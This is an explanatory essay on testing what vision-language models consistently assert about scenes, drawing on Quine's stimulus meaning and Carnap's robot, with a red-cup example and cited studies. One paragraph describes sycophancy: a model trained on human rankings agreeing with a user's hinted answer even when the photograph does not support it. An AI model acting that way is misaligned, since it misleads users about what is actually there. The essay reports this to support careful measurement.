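# Measuring what language models reliably assert about observational claims

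## Why one answer does not show what a model asserts

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Most current ones also accept images, which makes them vision-language models, and people can ask them questions about a scene that anyone could answer by looking. The answer to such a question is an observational claim, meaning that its truth depends on what is in view and hardly at all on background information. Measuring what a model reliably asserts means finding out which observational claims it consistently accepts, rejects or leaves open when asked repeatedly under slightly different conditions.

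Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a kitchen table and asked, "Is there a red cup on the table?" The photograph is the stimulus, the part of the input that presents the scene. If the model answers "yes", that one reply is only weak evidence that it accepts the claim, or that it does so because of the photograph.

This also matters for tests of honesty, which compare a model's output with what the tester thinks the model holds to be true. A tester who is wrong about that will mistake errors for lies, or lies for errors. The red cup is a good first example because anyone can check the photograph.

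### How a reply comes about

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to the *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling.

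For the cup question, most of the first token's probability might be split among "Yes", "No", "There" and "I", each of which can begin many different replies. "Yes", "Yes, next to the plate" and "There is one by the window" all count as assent, so the probability that the model assents is the sum of the probabilities of all such replies. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, write the distribution over replies as P(Y | x), the probability of each output Y given the input x, and a person who asks once gets a single draw from it.

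A setting called temperature changes how adventurous the draw is. The name comes from physics, where, as teaching notes from the University of New Mexico explain, a cold system stays near its lowest energy state and a hot one spreads out. The model first gives each token i a score z_i, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

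Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, a ratio of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the ratio becomes 16 to 1 and "Yes" rises to 94%. At T = 2 it shrinks to 2 to 1 and "Yes" falls to 67%. As T approaches 0, the probability of "Yes" approaches 100%.

Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs", although textbook accounts and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on generated computer code, treat it as the way to get the same output twice. Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, so a tester cannot turn the randomness down and has to repeat the question. By default, Claude Opus 5 also generates reasoning before it answers, and it returns that reasoning blank unless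 the customer asks for a summary. An early random choice in this hidden reasoning, such as "the object by the window looks like a cup", can affect everything after it, including the answer.

All the tokens that bear on the reply must fit in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. The window holds the photograph, the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and the reply as it is generated, up to a million tokens in recent Claude models. It usually also holds a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that the company or developer running the service places before the conversation. The University of Virginia calls this a "hidden prompt" in its guide for users, and Anthropic tells users in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, "You never see it." If an operator's system prompt allows only "yes" or "no", it rules out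 "I can't tell" before anyone asks about the cup. *Context*, used alone, means everything apart from the stimulus that can affect the answer: the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the wording of the question, the answer format, and the conditions under which the company serves the model.

The reply "Yes, there's a red cup right next to the plate!" sounds confident because of post-training, and its tone is weak evidence of how close the probabilities were. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. A base model continues text plausibly but does not dependably answer questions. Given the cup question, it might continue with "Is there a blue plate on the table?", as though completing a language exercise. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations, and then on human rankings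 of its replies that favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a character, "the Assistant", whose turn in a dialogue the model fills in by sampling. The paper distinguishes this character from the network that generates it, and is unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this description explains.

The model receives an image as additional tokens. A separate network, the vision encoder, typically cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each into a list of numbers (*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) introduces the designs in use). Another component converts these lists into the same format as word tokens, and the program puts them in the same sequence as the question. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical reports, calls them "visual words". In Gemma 3, an open model from Google,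 the encoder divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and then averages these down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token then represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

An image can lose detail before it reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, the service by default shrinks any image above a size limit. On models older than Claude 4.7, a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 1,456 by 819. A cup 40 pixels wide in the original is then about 15 pixels wide, roughly half the width of the 28-by-28-pixel block for which Claude uses one token. OpenAI's interface also resizes images, by rules that depend on the model and the level of detail. A tester who sees a red cup in the original file may therefore be looking at a more detailed image than the model received.

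This design does not force the answer to depend on the visual tokens. The model predicts each next token from the whole sequence, including the visual tokens and the text, and from what it learned in training about how such questions are usually answered.

### What else can produce a "yes"

Chance is the easiest alternative explanation for an answer to check, and on most questions it is probably a minor one. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. But total scores can be stable even when individual answers vary. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each of 2,500 questions right, independently, its total would typically move by about 0.8 points from run to run, and any one answer would still be wrong one time in five.

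*CogGym* (2026) is better evidence because it compares people and models item by item. At temperature 1.0, repeated runs of a model clustered on a single answer, with much less spread than among the human participants. Wu and colleagues also observe that one answer to a given prompt usually dominates, and they suggest that the prompt itself narrows what the model will do. So asking about the cup twenty times in the same words will reveal a verdict that is close to chance, as it might be for a cup half hidden behind a jug or one whose colour is between red and orange. Otherwise it will mostly produce the same "yes" twenty times. Those answers are not twenty independent pieces of evidence about the cup, because anything other than chance that produced the first "yes" was also present for the rest.

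A model can answer yes out of habit. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies this "yes-bias" in small, older models, which often answer yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the prompt contains. A model with a strong enough habit would also have said yes if asked whether the cup was green.

A model that says there is a cup on a kitchen table in a photo may be guessing from what kitchen tables usually hold. Such a guess will often be right, which makes it hard to notice. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from visual benchmarks without the images, and the models answered as if the images were there.

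The user's phrasing can also influence the answer. "I'm sure I left my red cup on the table, can you see it?" contains the same question but strongly hints at the answer the user wants. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so post-training on human rankings can reward agreement. A model trained this way may agree that the cup is there even when the photograph doesn't show it.

Repeating a question only helps show whether the answer was due to chance. To detect whether the model answered out of habit, guessed, or deferred to the user, a tester has to change the question, the scene, or what the user has revealed.

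### True, stable, coherent, believed

Suppose the tester does all that and has a few hundred answers about the table. Four questions about them are easy to confuse. Is the "yes" true? Is it stable, meaning that the verdict stays the same across changes irrelevant to whether there is a red cup? Is it coherent with the model's other answers, including its verdicts on related claims, its bets and its stated probabilities? Does it express a belief?

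Whether a claim is true depends only on the claim and the photograph, so a person can check it without consulting the model. The other three properties concern the model. Even in ordinary cases, an answer can have some of the four properties and lack others. A model that answers yes to everything is stable about the red cup, and is right whenever there is one, but it becomes incoherent when someone asks whether the table is empty. A model may correctly answer yes to "Is there a red cup on the table?" and no to "Does the table have a red cup on it?", which makes the first answer true but unstable. And a model that has received no photograph may invent a table with a red cup on it and describe it consistently through a long conversation.

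Stability and truth tend to go together, but how closely varies greatly by task. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and scored stability by how far the distribution of answers shifted, without checking whether any answer was right. They then compared the scores with the facts. Averaged over 16 models, a correct answer scored as more stable than an incorrect one about 92% of the time on arithmetic word problems and about 60% of the time on high-school statistics, where chance would give 50%. These tasks were text-only, so the figures do not carry over directly to cups and photographs. Errors can be stable too. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about a project management method and found that scores moved by at most 1.6 points over five runs, while the models' mistakes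 fell into recurring patterns.

Belief is the hardest of the four to determine, partly because a model can contain information that its answer does not use. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a vision-language model. On questions about images with some objects masked out, the classifiers identified which objects were present with more than 95% accuracy. The model's output layer still favoured absent objects that usually appear alongside the visible ones. If such a model wrongly reports a red cup beside a saucer, its internal states may well contain the information that no cup is there. Even then, the report may not contradict a belief, because information that a classifier can extract does not necessarily guide the model's behaviour.

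Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and Millière and Buckner survey the positions. Cappelen and Dever hold that if a model can literally answer a question, as everyday practice assumes, it also has the beliefs behind the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have internal representations of the world but doubt that these amount to full beliefs. One reason for doubt is that models' answers shift with the prompt. Stable answers would not be enough to show belief, though, because a model that always answers yes is also stable.

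Counting answers and treating the proportion as a degree of belief does not work either. Millière and Buckner report an objection from Keeling and Street that such counts depend on settings the user controls. With the figures used earlier, the same model shown the same table would answer "yes" in about 80 of 100 runs at temperature 1 and about 94 at temperature 0.5. Reading the probabilities directly avoids that problem, but they are probabilities of tokens, so we would still need an argument connecting the probability of the word "Yes" with confidence that there is a red cup.

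## Assent and dissent prompted by a situation

Two philosophers worked out how to learn from a subject's yes and no answers without first knowing what the subject believes. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagined a linguist questioning people whose language no outsider had learned. Rudolf Carnap, in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), considered a German speaker called Karl and then a robot. In both procedures, the investigator presents a word or sentence to the subject in a series of situations and classifies each reply as assent (yes), dissent (no) or abstention (neither).

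### Why the linguist has to ask

Quine's linguist translates a language with no known relatives, without an interpreter or a dictionary. The only evidence is what the speakers are exposed to and how they behave. When a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist would learn little by waiting for more remarks of this kind. Suppose the language has three short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit could truthfully say any of them but will say one. After a month the linguist has three lists of occasions that don't overlap. The lists don't show that the speaker would have agreed to "Animal" every time he volunteered "Rabbit", and to "White" some of those times. To find this out, the linguist has to ask the sentences as questions, in situations chosen to distinguish between their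 possible meanings.

A model's free descriptions leave the same gap. If it captions the kitchen photograph "a breakfast table with a plate and some toast", it may have missed the red cup or left it out. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, measured this gap in LLaVA-1.6, a small open model. Agate collected 40 captions for each of 83 images that can be seen in two ways, such as a cube viewed from above or below. For ten images, at least 95% of the captions committed to neither reading ("a wireframe drawing of a cube"). When Agate then asked about those ten, "Is this an X or a Y?", the model chose a reading for all of them. For seven, at least 70% of its choices were for the same reading. For the other three, all cubes, its choices split about evenly.

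Quine recognized that a linguist who supplies the words when asking a question may slant the data by suggestion. Agate's second question named two readings and did not offer a way to decline both. The even split on the cubes suggests that the question forced a choice that the drawing did not settle. A lopsided split is harder to interpret because it could come from the image or from a preference for one of the two words, and a tester would have to change the image to find out which.

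The linguist also has to discover which replies mean yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide because, as Quine notes, Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose speakers keep answering questions with either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat a speaker's own remark back as a question, and if the usual reply is "Evet", then "Evet" probably means yes. The linguist can also answer speakers' remarks with each word in turn, and the word they take more calmly is probably the yes. Neither check is conclusive, and if the translation later runs into extraordinary difficulties, the linguist may have to drop the guess and make another. The first check also works on a model whose replies are hard to classify, by turning a statement from the model's own description of the photograph into a question for it.

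### What prompts a verdict

A speaker may assent to a sentence in a situation that has nothing to do with the assent. In Quine's example, the sentence says roughly that someone is away tracking a giraffe. On the day of the hunt, the speaker assents whenever the linguist asks, whether or not a rabbit is running past. On another day he dissents, again regardless of the rabbit. A linguist who asked only once, with a rabbit in view, might conclude that the rabbit helped prompt the assent.

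Quine's remedy is the reversal test. The linguist asks the question and gets one verdict, then presents something new, asks again and gets the opposite verdict. The new stimulation therefore prompted the change. For the cup, the tester shows a table with only a plate on it, asks whether there is a red cup, and gets a no. The tester then shows the same table with a red cup added, asks in the same words, and gets a yes.

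The scene prompts the yes, but the scene and the question together elicit it. Agate's ten images stayed the same while the question changed, so the new question caused the move from no commitment to commitment. In the reversal test the question stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the scene.

The scene, for Quine, is the pattern of light that reaches the eye. A good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same verdict as a real one, and a real rabbit in bad light might not prompt it. For a model, the counterpart is the image the network receives after any resizing. Shrinking the cup to a few pixels changes the stimulus, even though the actual cup in the kitchen is the same. Quine also includes the whole visual field, because dissent depends on all of it. A crop showing only the plate cannot justify answering no to a question about the rest of the table.

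Quine uses the reversal test to define stimulus meaning. A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S, for a given speaker at a given time, if there is some stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent from S when asked after σ′, then assent when asked again after σ. Swapping assent and dissent gives the *negative stimulus meaning*, and the stimulus meaning of S is the pair of the two sets.

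The definition uses "would" because most of the stimulations in the sets will never occur. Quine compares this to calling something soluble, which tells us what it would do in water even if it stays dry. The linguist samples the speaker's dispositions and extrapolates. Some stimulations belong to neither set, such as a glimpse too poor to decide on. If the verdict never changes, both sets are empty. For example, if a model answers yes to the cup question for every possible picture, its affirmative stimulus meaning is empty because no picture prompts the yes. A tester who only counted yes answers would wrongly think the set contained every picture.

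Quine counts as the present stimulation a stretch of experience up to some maximum length, which he calls the *modulus*. A single instant would be too short, because a rabbit-shaped image flashed in the middle of an otherwise rabbitless sequence might not prompt a yes, although the same image would do so in a longer view of a rabbit. Earlier experience may still affect the answer, but it is no longer part of what the speaker is answering about. Quine lets investigators set the modulus as a working standard to suit themselves, and a longer one admits stimulations that were previously too long to count. In his ideal experiment, the speaker wears a blindfold before and after each exposure.

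### The robot with three inputs

Carnap wanted to show that what a word means to a speaker is a fact that observation can settle, which Quine had questioned. Suppose two linguists have asked Karl about every animal within reach and agree on which ones he calls "Pferd". One enters "horse" in the dictionary and the other enters "horse or unicorn". Karl's answers about real animals fit both entries. Carnap's solution is to ask about animals that do not exist. The linguist can describe a horse-like animal with one horn in the middle of its forehead, point to a horse and describe the change, or show Karl a picture, and then ask whether he would call that a "Pferd". If Karl says no, that is evidence for "horse".

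The general method is to start with an object to which the word applies and vary its size, shape, colour and so on, to see which variations the word still applies to. This gives two properties, F1 and F2. Karl affirms the word of an object if and only if it has F1, and denies it if and only if it has F2. Objects with neither property form the *zone of vagueness*, where he gives no verdict.

That zone looks larger or smaller depending on which cases the linguist includes. Karl has almost no trouble deciding which living animals are human, but he hesitates over many imagined creatures halfway between a man and a lion or a man and a hawk, since he has never needed to decide about them. Cups have similar borderline cases. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) describes an experiment in which the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of cups,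 mugs and bowls. They agreed about typical shapes but disagreed about a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. Labov's result is about differences between people, though, while F1 and F2 describe one speaker, who may be quite sure where cups end even if a neighbour is equally sure of a different boundary.

Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, pointed out a problem with this definition. If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and answers yes to "Hund?" (dog), the fox meets the definition's condition for being a "Hund" in Karl's language. Counting only what Karl says more often than not doesn't help if this is the only fox he has ever met, because the fox then fails the condition for "Fuchs" (fox). The natural fix is to refer to the condition that Karl *believes* the object meets, and Chisholm reports that Carnap conceded something close to this. A single verdict therefore can't show whether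 a subject uses a word differently or has misidentified the object. A model that answers yes to "cup?" for a photograph of a red bowl may apply "cup" to bowls, or it may have mistaken the bowl for a cup. A clearer photograph should correct the mistake but not change the usage.

Carnap replaced Karl with a robot because an engineer can know the inside of a robot far better than anyone in 1955 could know Karl's brain. The robot has three inputs. Input A is an organ of sight, to which the investigator presents an object. Input B takes a description of a kind of object in the robot's own language. A and B never operate at the same time. Input C takes the word under test. The robot then affirms, denies or abstains. It abstains if, for example, the view at A or the description at B is not enough to decide.

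The investigator starts with A and works out F1 and F2 for a few simple words, either by presenting objects or by calculating what the robot would do if someone presented them. Descriptions at B may use only words that the investigator has already interpreted in this way, and never the word at C. Otherwise, the robot could agree that a "unicorn" is a unicorn without revealing what it counts as one. The robot affirms the word at C if the description logically implies one condition, G1, denies it if the description implies another, G2, and otherwise abstains.

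Carnap describes two ways to find out what the robot would do. In the behaviouristic method, the investigator supplies inputs and records the responses. In structure analysis, the investigator calculates the responses from the blueprint and the laws of physics. Carnap compares this to finding a car's acceleration at ten miles an hour on a flat road, which someone can measure by driving the car or calculate by studying the engine. Structure analysis is more powerful where it is possible, because it can yield the general condition F1 directly, without sampling one object after another.

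It can also lead to a contradiction, which input B avoids. For example, an engineer who uses the laws of physics to predict the robot's behaviour cannot consistently suppose that someone shows it liquid iron at 60 °F, because those laws imply that iron is solid at that temperature. But the engineer can suppose that someone feeds the robot a card describing liquid iron at 60 °F, because the card violates no physical law.

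### A vision-language model in the robot's place

A vision-language model has close counterparts to all the parts of Carnap's robot. The image corresponds to input A, a described scene to input B, and the question to the word at input C. The model's reply, once the tester has classified it, corresponds to the verdict. A question such as "Is there a red cup on the table?" is a whole sentence, as in Quine's procedure, while Carnap's input C takes a single word. The tester would need at least "red", "cup" and "on the table" to put the same question to the robot.

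Carnap's rule for input B still helps testers avoid a common mistake. If a tester writes "There is a red cup on the table" and then asks whether there is a red cup on the table, the model can get the answer by matching words. The tester could follow the rule more closely by writing "Beside the plate stands a small drinking vessel with a handle, the colour of a ripe tomato." This still falls short of Carnap's standard, since nobody has first checked with pictures how the model uses "vessel" or "handle". In practice, testers assume the model uses these words as they do.

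The form of the question also matters. A model answers "Here is the scene; is there a red cup?" by giving a verdict, but to answer "If you saw such a scene, would you say there was a red cup?" it has to predict its own verdict, and it may predict wrongly. Quine noticed this difference between his method, in which the linguist judges what the speaker would say if stimulated, and Carnap's, in which the linguist asks the speaker to judge.

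*Carnap's Robot Redux* puts a language model in the robot's role. Allen gives the model a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, then asks whether the individual falls under the concept. This tests how well the model applies a definition it is given. Carnap's robot receives no definition, and the point of questioning it is to discover one, so a tester who wants to learn how a model uses "cup" has to leave the definition out.

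Unlike the robot, current models can take both inputs at once. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives models an image with a caption that describes a different scene, and tells them to report either the image or the caption. In the red cup test, such a caption would spoil the result, because a yes could come from the picture or from the words.

Treating a picture and a description with the same content as interchangeable is also unsafe. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same exam questions and equations as typed text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture. They counted only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly. The least consistent model gave the same answer in all three forms on 7% of these questions, and the most consistent, GPT-5-mini, on 91%. The images contained printed text,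 so the figures do not carry over to photographs of scenes such as kitchens. But they show that a model can read the same content correctly in both forms and still answer differently, which is reason enough to record verdicts on images and descriptions in separate columns.

The model differs from Quine's speaker mainly in having already learned our language. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist with engineers who try to work out what a vision system designates. The comparison only partly fits a chatbot, because the tester can ask in English from the start and seldom has to guess which word means yes. The tester is still checking, among other things, whether the model's "cup" covers exactly what the tester's does, and the model's fluency makes it easy to assume that it does.

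One way around this is to teach the model a new word and vary the specimen step by step, much as Carnap proposed for "Pferd". Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models a picture of an object with an invented name, then a version altered in up to 20 steps, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 their agreement that both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 of the picture pairs on the same scale. For both models and people, colour shifts had little effect on the ratings, while missing parts and distorted shapes had a large effect. But the models accepted the names for much more heavily altered objects. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating had fallen below 3, "somewhat disagree", while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

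A follow-up test on one of the models, Qwen2-VL, makes it doubtful that the models' F1, in Carnap's terms, is wider than people's. When Tür and colleagues paired completely different objects, Qwen2-VL still gave a 6, "agree", in 30% of cases. At least for that model, some of the apparent breadth comes from a tendency to agree whatever the pictures show. Familiar vocabulary also interfered with the invented names. When asked to name pictures, the models used these names least for objects that already had ordinary ones, such as a chair newly named "blomwich".

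Structure analysis seems possible for open models, since anyone can download the equivalent of the blueprint, but finding a general condition for "red cup" would require understanding the network's internal workings, which is much harder with billions of numbers than with cogwheels. Running the network on one photograph gives the answer only for that photograph. This is still the behaviouristic method, although the tester can read the exact probability of each next token, where Carnap could only record a response.

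### The red cup, scene by scene

Quine assumed that a speaker gives one verdict to a given stimulation at a given time. If the same stimulation prompted a yes and later a no, he would conclude that the sentence had changed its meaning for the speaker. A model can give both verdicts to the same photograph a minute apart, with no change except in the random draw. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara et al., 2025) describes showing small open models 957 plain patches of colour and asking 100 times about each, "What would you call this color?" Qwen2.5 gave 14 colour names in at least half the runs on some patch, but only two in all 100 runs on any patch. For GLM4.1V, the corresponding counts were 30 and 24. Part of the difference between the models comes from vocabulary, since a model that can choose between "blue" and "light blue" can vary more than one that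 says "blue" every time. A yes-or-no question about red would remove that source of variation but leave the uncertainty about where red ends.

When a model's answers are partly random, one reversal is weak evidence that the picture affected them. A model that ignores the picture and answers yes half the time will answer no and then yes in a quarter of all pairs. A few repetitions solve this problem. If the picture made no difference and each answer was an independent draw with the same probability p of a yes, the probability of five noes to the empty table and five yeses to the table with the cup would be p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is at most 1 in 1,024. Each run should start a new conversation, which serves as Quine's blindfold. Otherwise the first answer stays in the context window, and the model may repeat it for consistency.

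Quine's sets then need a threshold θ, above one half, that says how often a verdict must occur to count. With the question q and the context c fixed, the affirmative set becomes:

A = { σ : P(yes | σ, q, c) ≥ θ, and P(no | σ′, q, c) ≥ θ for some σ′ }

The negative set is defined the same way, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The table applies these definitions to the cup example, with θ set to 90% and 30 new conversations per scene. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The numbers are invented.

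| Scene | Yes | No | Can't tell | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph: table with a plate | 0 | 30 | 0 | Negative |
| Same, with a red cup added | 30 | 0 | 0 | Affirmative |
| Same, with the cup recoloured green | 0 | 30 | 0 | Negative |
| Same, with the cup recoloured between red and orange | 16 | 13 | 1 | Neither |
| Same, with the red cup almost hidden behind a jug | 5 | 4 | 21 | Neither |
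| Description: a small drinking vessel with a handle, the colour of a ripe tomato | 27 | 0 | 3 | Too close to call |

Adding the red cup changes the model's answer from no to yes, so something about the edited photograph prompts the yes. The model still answers no when the edited-in cup is green, so neither the shape of a cup nor traces of editing can be enough on their own. The model answered yes to the red cup in all 30 runs, which a model with a true rate of 90% would do only about 4% of the time. This is enough to place the red cup in the affirmative set with some confidence. The described vessel scores exactly 90%, so its true rate could easily be above or below the 90% threshold. More runs would settle which, and a different threshold could change its classification.

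The orange-red cup and the hidden cup both fall between the sets. A photograph from the other side of the jug would settle the case of the hidden cup, but no better view would help with the orange-red one, because it is unclear where "red" stops. Carnap set ignorance aside "for simplicity" when he used the size of the middle class to measure vagueness. Someone testing a model has to separate ignorance from vagueness. The replies here give some indication of which is which, since the model mostly answers "can't tell" for the hidden cup but is split between yes and no for the orange-red one.

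Suppose the conversation about the hidden cup had begun with an earlier photograph, taken before anyone moved the jug, in which the red cup stood in plain view. The model might well answer yes 30 times out of 30. Whether the present stimulus prompted those answers depends on the modulus. If the stimulus is only the latest image, the earlier photograph is background information, and the answers are evidence about the influence of context. If the stimulus is every image in the conversation, the answers are evidence about the scene. Both photographs sit in the same context window as the question, so the model's input doesn't settle which modulus to use. The tester has to choose one, state it and keep to it.

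## What makes a claim observational

The earlier photograph can change the model's answer only because the jug hides most of the cup. If the cup were in plain view, a model or a person would say yes with or without the photograph. Quine uses the term *collateral information* for background information that affects a verdict but is not in the present scene. The less such information affects the verdicts on a claim, the more observational the claim is.

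### Verdicts that last and verdicts that don't

Quine first sorts sentences by how long a verdict on them lasts. Each yes or no to an *occasion sentence*, such as "Red" or "His face is dirty", needs a new prompt from the present scene. A speaker can repeat an old verdict on a *standing sentence* without a new prompt. The difference is one of degree, since "The crocuses are out" needs a prompt about once a year and "The Times has come" about once a day. The boundary depends on the modulus, the length of stimulation that the investigator chooses to count as present.

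"There is a red cup on the table" is an occasion sentence, because it has to be judged again for each new table. "Ripe tomatoes are red" is a standing sentence, and a model can judge it from training without a picture.

Observation sentences are the occasion sentences that leave little room for collateral information, which is what a speaker knows beyond what he is currently observing. Quine's rabbit sentence, "Gavagai", leaves a fair amount of room for it. A speaker who glimpses only a movement in the grass may say yes because he recently saw rabbits there. He may also recognise a distant blur as a rabbit because he sees a long-winged local fly that stays near rabbits and is unknown to the linguist translating his language. The linguist can rule out the effect of what one person happened to see by asking other speakers on other days. That doesn't help with the fly, because every speaker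 knows about it. Quine doubts that any experiment could separate what "Gavagai" means from what the whole community knows about rabbits.

Quine's definition relies only on agreement between speakers. The more nearly different speakers say yes to an occasion sentence in the same scenes, and no in the same scenes, the more observational it is.

### From "red" to "the bridge is unsafe"

"Red" is near the top of Quine's scale of observationality. Someone who calls an object red may change their mind on learning that the lamp has a red filter, but little other information would matter. Background knowledge matters more for "cup". A viewer who knows that an object is a candle holder or a solid plaster prop may deny that it is a cup, even if it looks exactly like one. Quine makes the same point about "rabbit" with papier-mâché rabbits.

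"Bachelor" ranks lowest in observationality. A speaker uses a man's face only to recognise him, then relies on memory to judge whether he is a bachelor. Two speakers who know different people will often disagree about the same face. A linguist who collected the faces that prompted a yes would find no visible feature they share, and so could not predict which face would prompt the next yes.

Where "The bridge is unsafe" falls on the scale depends on the scene. If half the deck has fallen into the river, everyone agrees. If the bridge looks sound, an engineer who has read the inspection report may call it unsafe while a driver does not. An average over many bridges would hide this difference, so it is better to ask about something visible, such as a gap in the deck.

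People also disagree about whether a cup between red and orange is red, which Quine attributes to vagueness. This kind of disagreement grows smoothly as the colour moves away from a clear red, and speakers hesitate. Disagreement from collateral information is more irregular, and each speaker may be quite sure.

### What two observers share

Quine can say that the same scene prompts two speakers only if something is the same for both. *Word and Object* describes a visual stimulation as a pattern of light reaching the eye, but Quine later said he had meant the firing of the speaker's sensory receptors. No two people have the same receptors in the same layout, so on that reading no two people receive the same stimulation.

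Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, traces how Quine tried to define observation sentences given that people's receptors differ. In 1981 Quine called a sentence observational for a speaker if that speaker gives the same verdict on it whenever the same receptors fire. Lars Bergström objected that a sentence could pass this test for every speaker even if they all said yes to it in different situations. Donald Davidson proposed comparing the objects speakers respond to, such as a rabbit, instead of their receptors. Quine declined, partly because "It's dark" is about no particular object, and partly because Davidson's proposal assumes that people with different nerves can talk about the same rabbit, which Quine wanted to explain. In 1996 he settled on the answer that natural selection has given people similar standards for what resembles what, so two people whose receptors differ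 will still each find one rabbit scene like another.

Kemp would rather measure just outside the body. Kemp's thought experiment is to remove the observer from the scene and record what arrives in a layer about a centimetre thick around the gap. Each record ⟨O, L, f, v⟩ lists the question, the location, the physical force or substance there, and the verdict. One of Kemp's examples is ⟨"Rotten eggs?", the nose, hydrogen sulphide, affirmative⟩. For sight, the instrument is a pinhole camera midway between the eyes. The investigator collects such records from many people and keeps those that hold for at least, say, 95% of them. The result is the sentence's *stimulus field*, which different observers can share because it contains nothing from inside anyone's head.

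Models need a way to identify a shared stimulus even more than people do, because they have no common ancestors whose survival depended on recognizing objects such as rabbits. Many models learned from human-written captions, which may explain why their verdicts resemble ours but doesn't identify a stimulus they share. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same images to 20 models, but each model's software prepared them differently. PaliGemma received 224 by 224 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 received 336 by 336, and LLaMA-3.2 could take up to four tiles of 560 by 560. A cup 40 pixels wide in a photograph 1,120 pixels square would be 8 pixels wide for PaliGemma, 12 for LLaVA-1.5 and 40 for LLaMA-3.2.

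The image file the tester sends is the best candidate for a shared field, because every model is given the same file before any processing and a person can open it too. The tester should still look at the resized versions and use only scenes in which the cup is still recognizable after the coarsest resizing. Otherwise two models may disagree simply because one of them received the cup as an eight-pixel smudge.

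### Does everyone see through a theory?

Philosophers of science often object that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people report seeing depends on what they already believe, so no observation is neutral between rival beliefs. Even "There is a red cup" implies much more than the light reaching the eye shows. It implies that there is a solid object with an inside and a back, and that the object will still be there when no one is looking.

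Quine accepts that the sentence is theoretical when read word by word, with "cup" referring to lasting objects. But a child can learn such a sentence whole, as a response to a type of scene, before being able to refer to anything. Quine never quite settled what this meant for observationality. By Kemp's account, he treated it as a matter of degree in 1960, all-or-nothing in 1992, a matter of degree again in 1993, and all-or-nothing again in 1996, with theoretical content as a separate scale.

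The 1960 version suits a tester best. It allows that background beliefs could affect any verdict and leaves open how much they do. For simple perceptual claims, the effect may be small. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) reviews experiments on whether people's words for colours, shapes and textures change what they perceive. The effects are typically small, and researchers dispute how well they replicate and whether language acts on early perception or only on the later decision. A tester who records verdicts doesn't need to settle that last dispute, since a verdict includes both stages.

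The objection is partly right, because agreement cannot expose a belief that everyone shares, as with the rabbit-fly. Models trained on much the same text and pictures share many beliefs, including that kitchen tables often have cups on them, and twenty models might agree about the red cup because of that belief. The comparison therefore has to include people, as well as some scenes in which the shared belief is wrong.

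### Turning the definition into a measurement

An experiment based on this definition would keep the photograph and the question fixed, vary what the respondent knows, and compare the verdicts. One group of runs might begin with the note "This family collects red cups" and another with "This family owns only green cups". Human participants can read the same notes.

Let p be the probability of a yes with one note and p′ the probability with the other, and suppose that the only answers are yes and no. One answer from each group will disagree with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Some of that disagreement is just chance, because two answers given after the same note can also differ, with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first note and 2p′(1 − p′) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves a simple measure of the effect of the background:

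background effect = (p − p′)²

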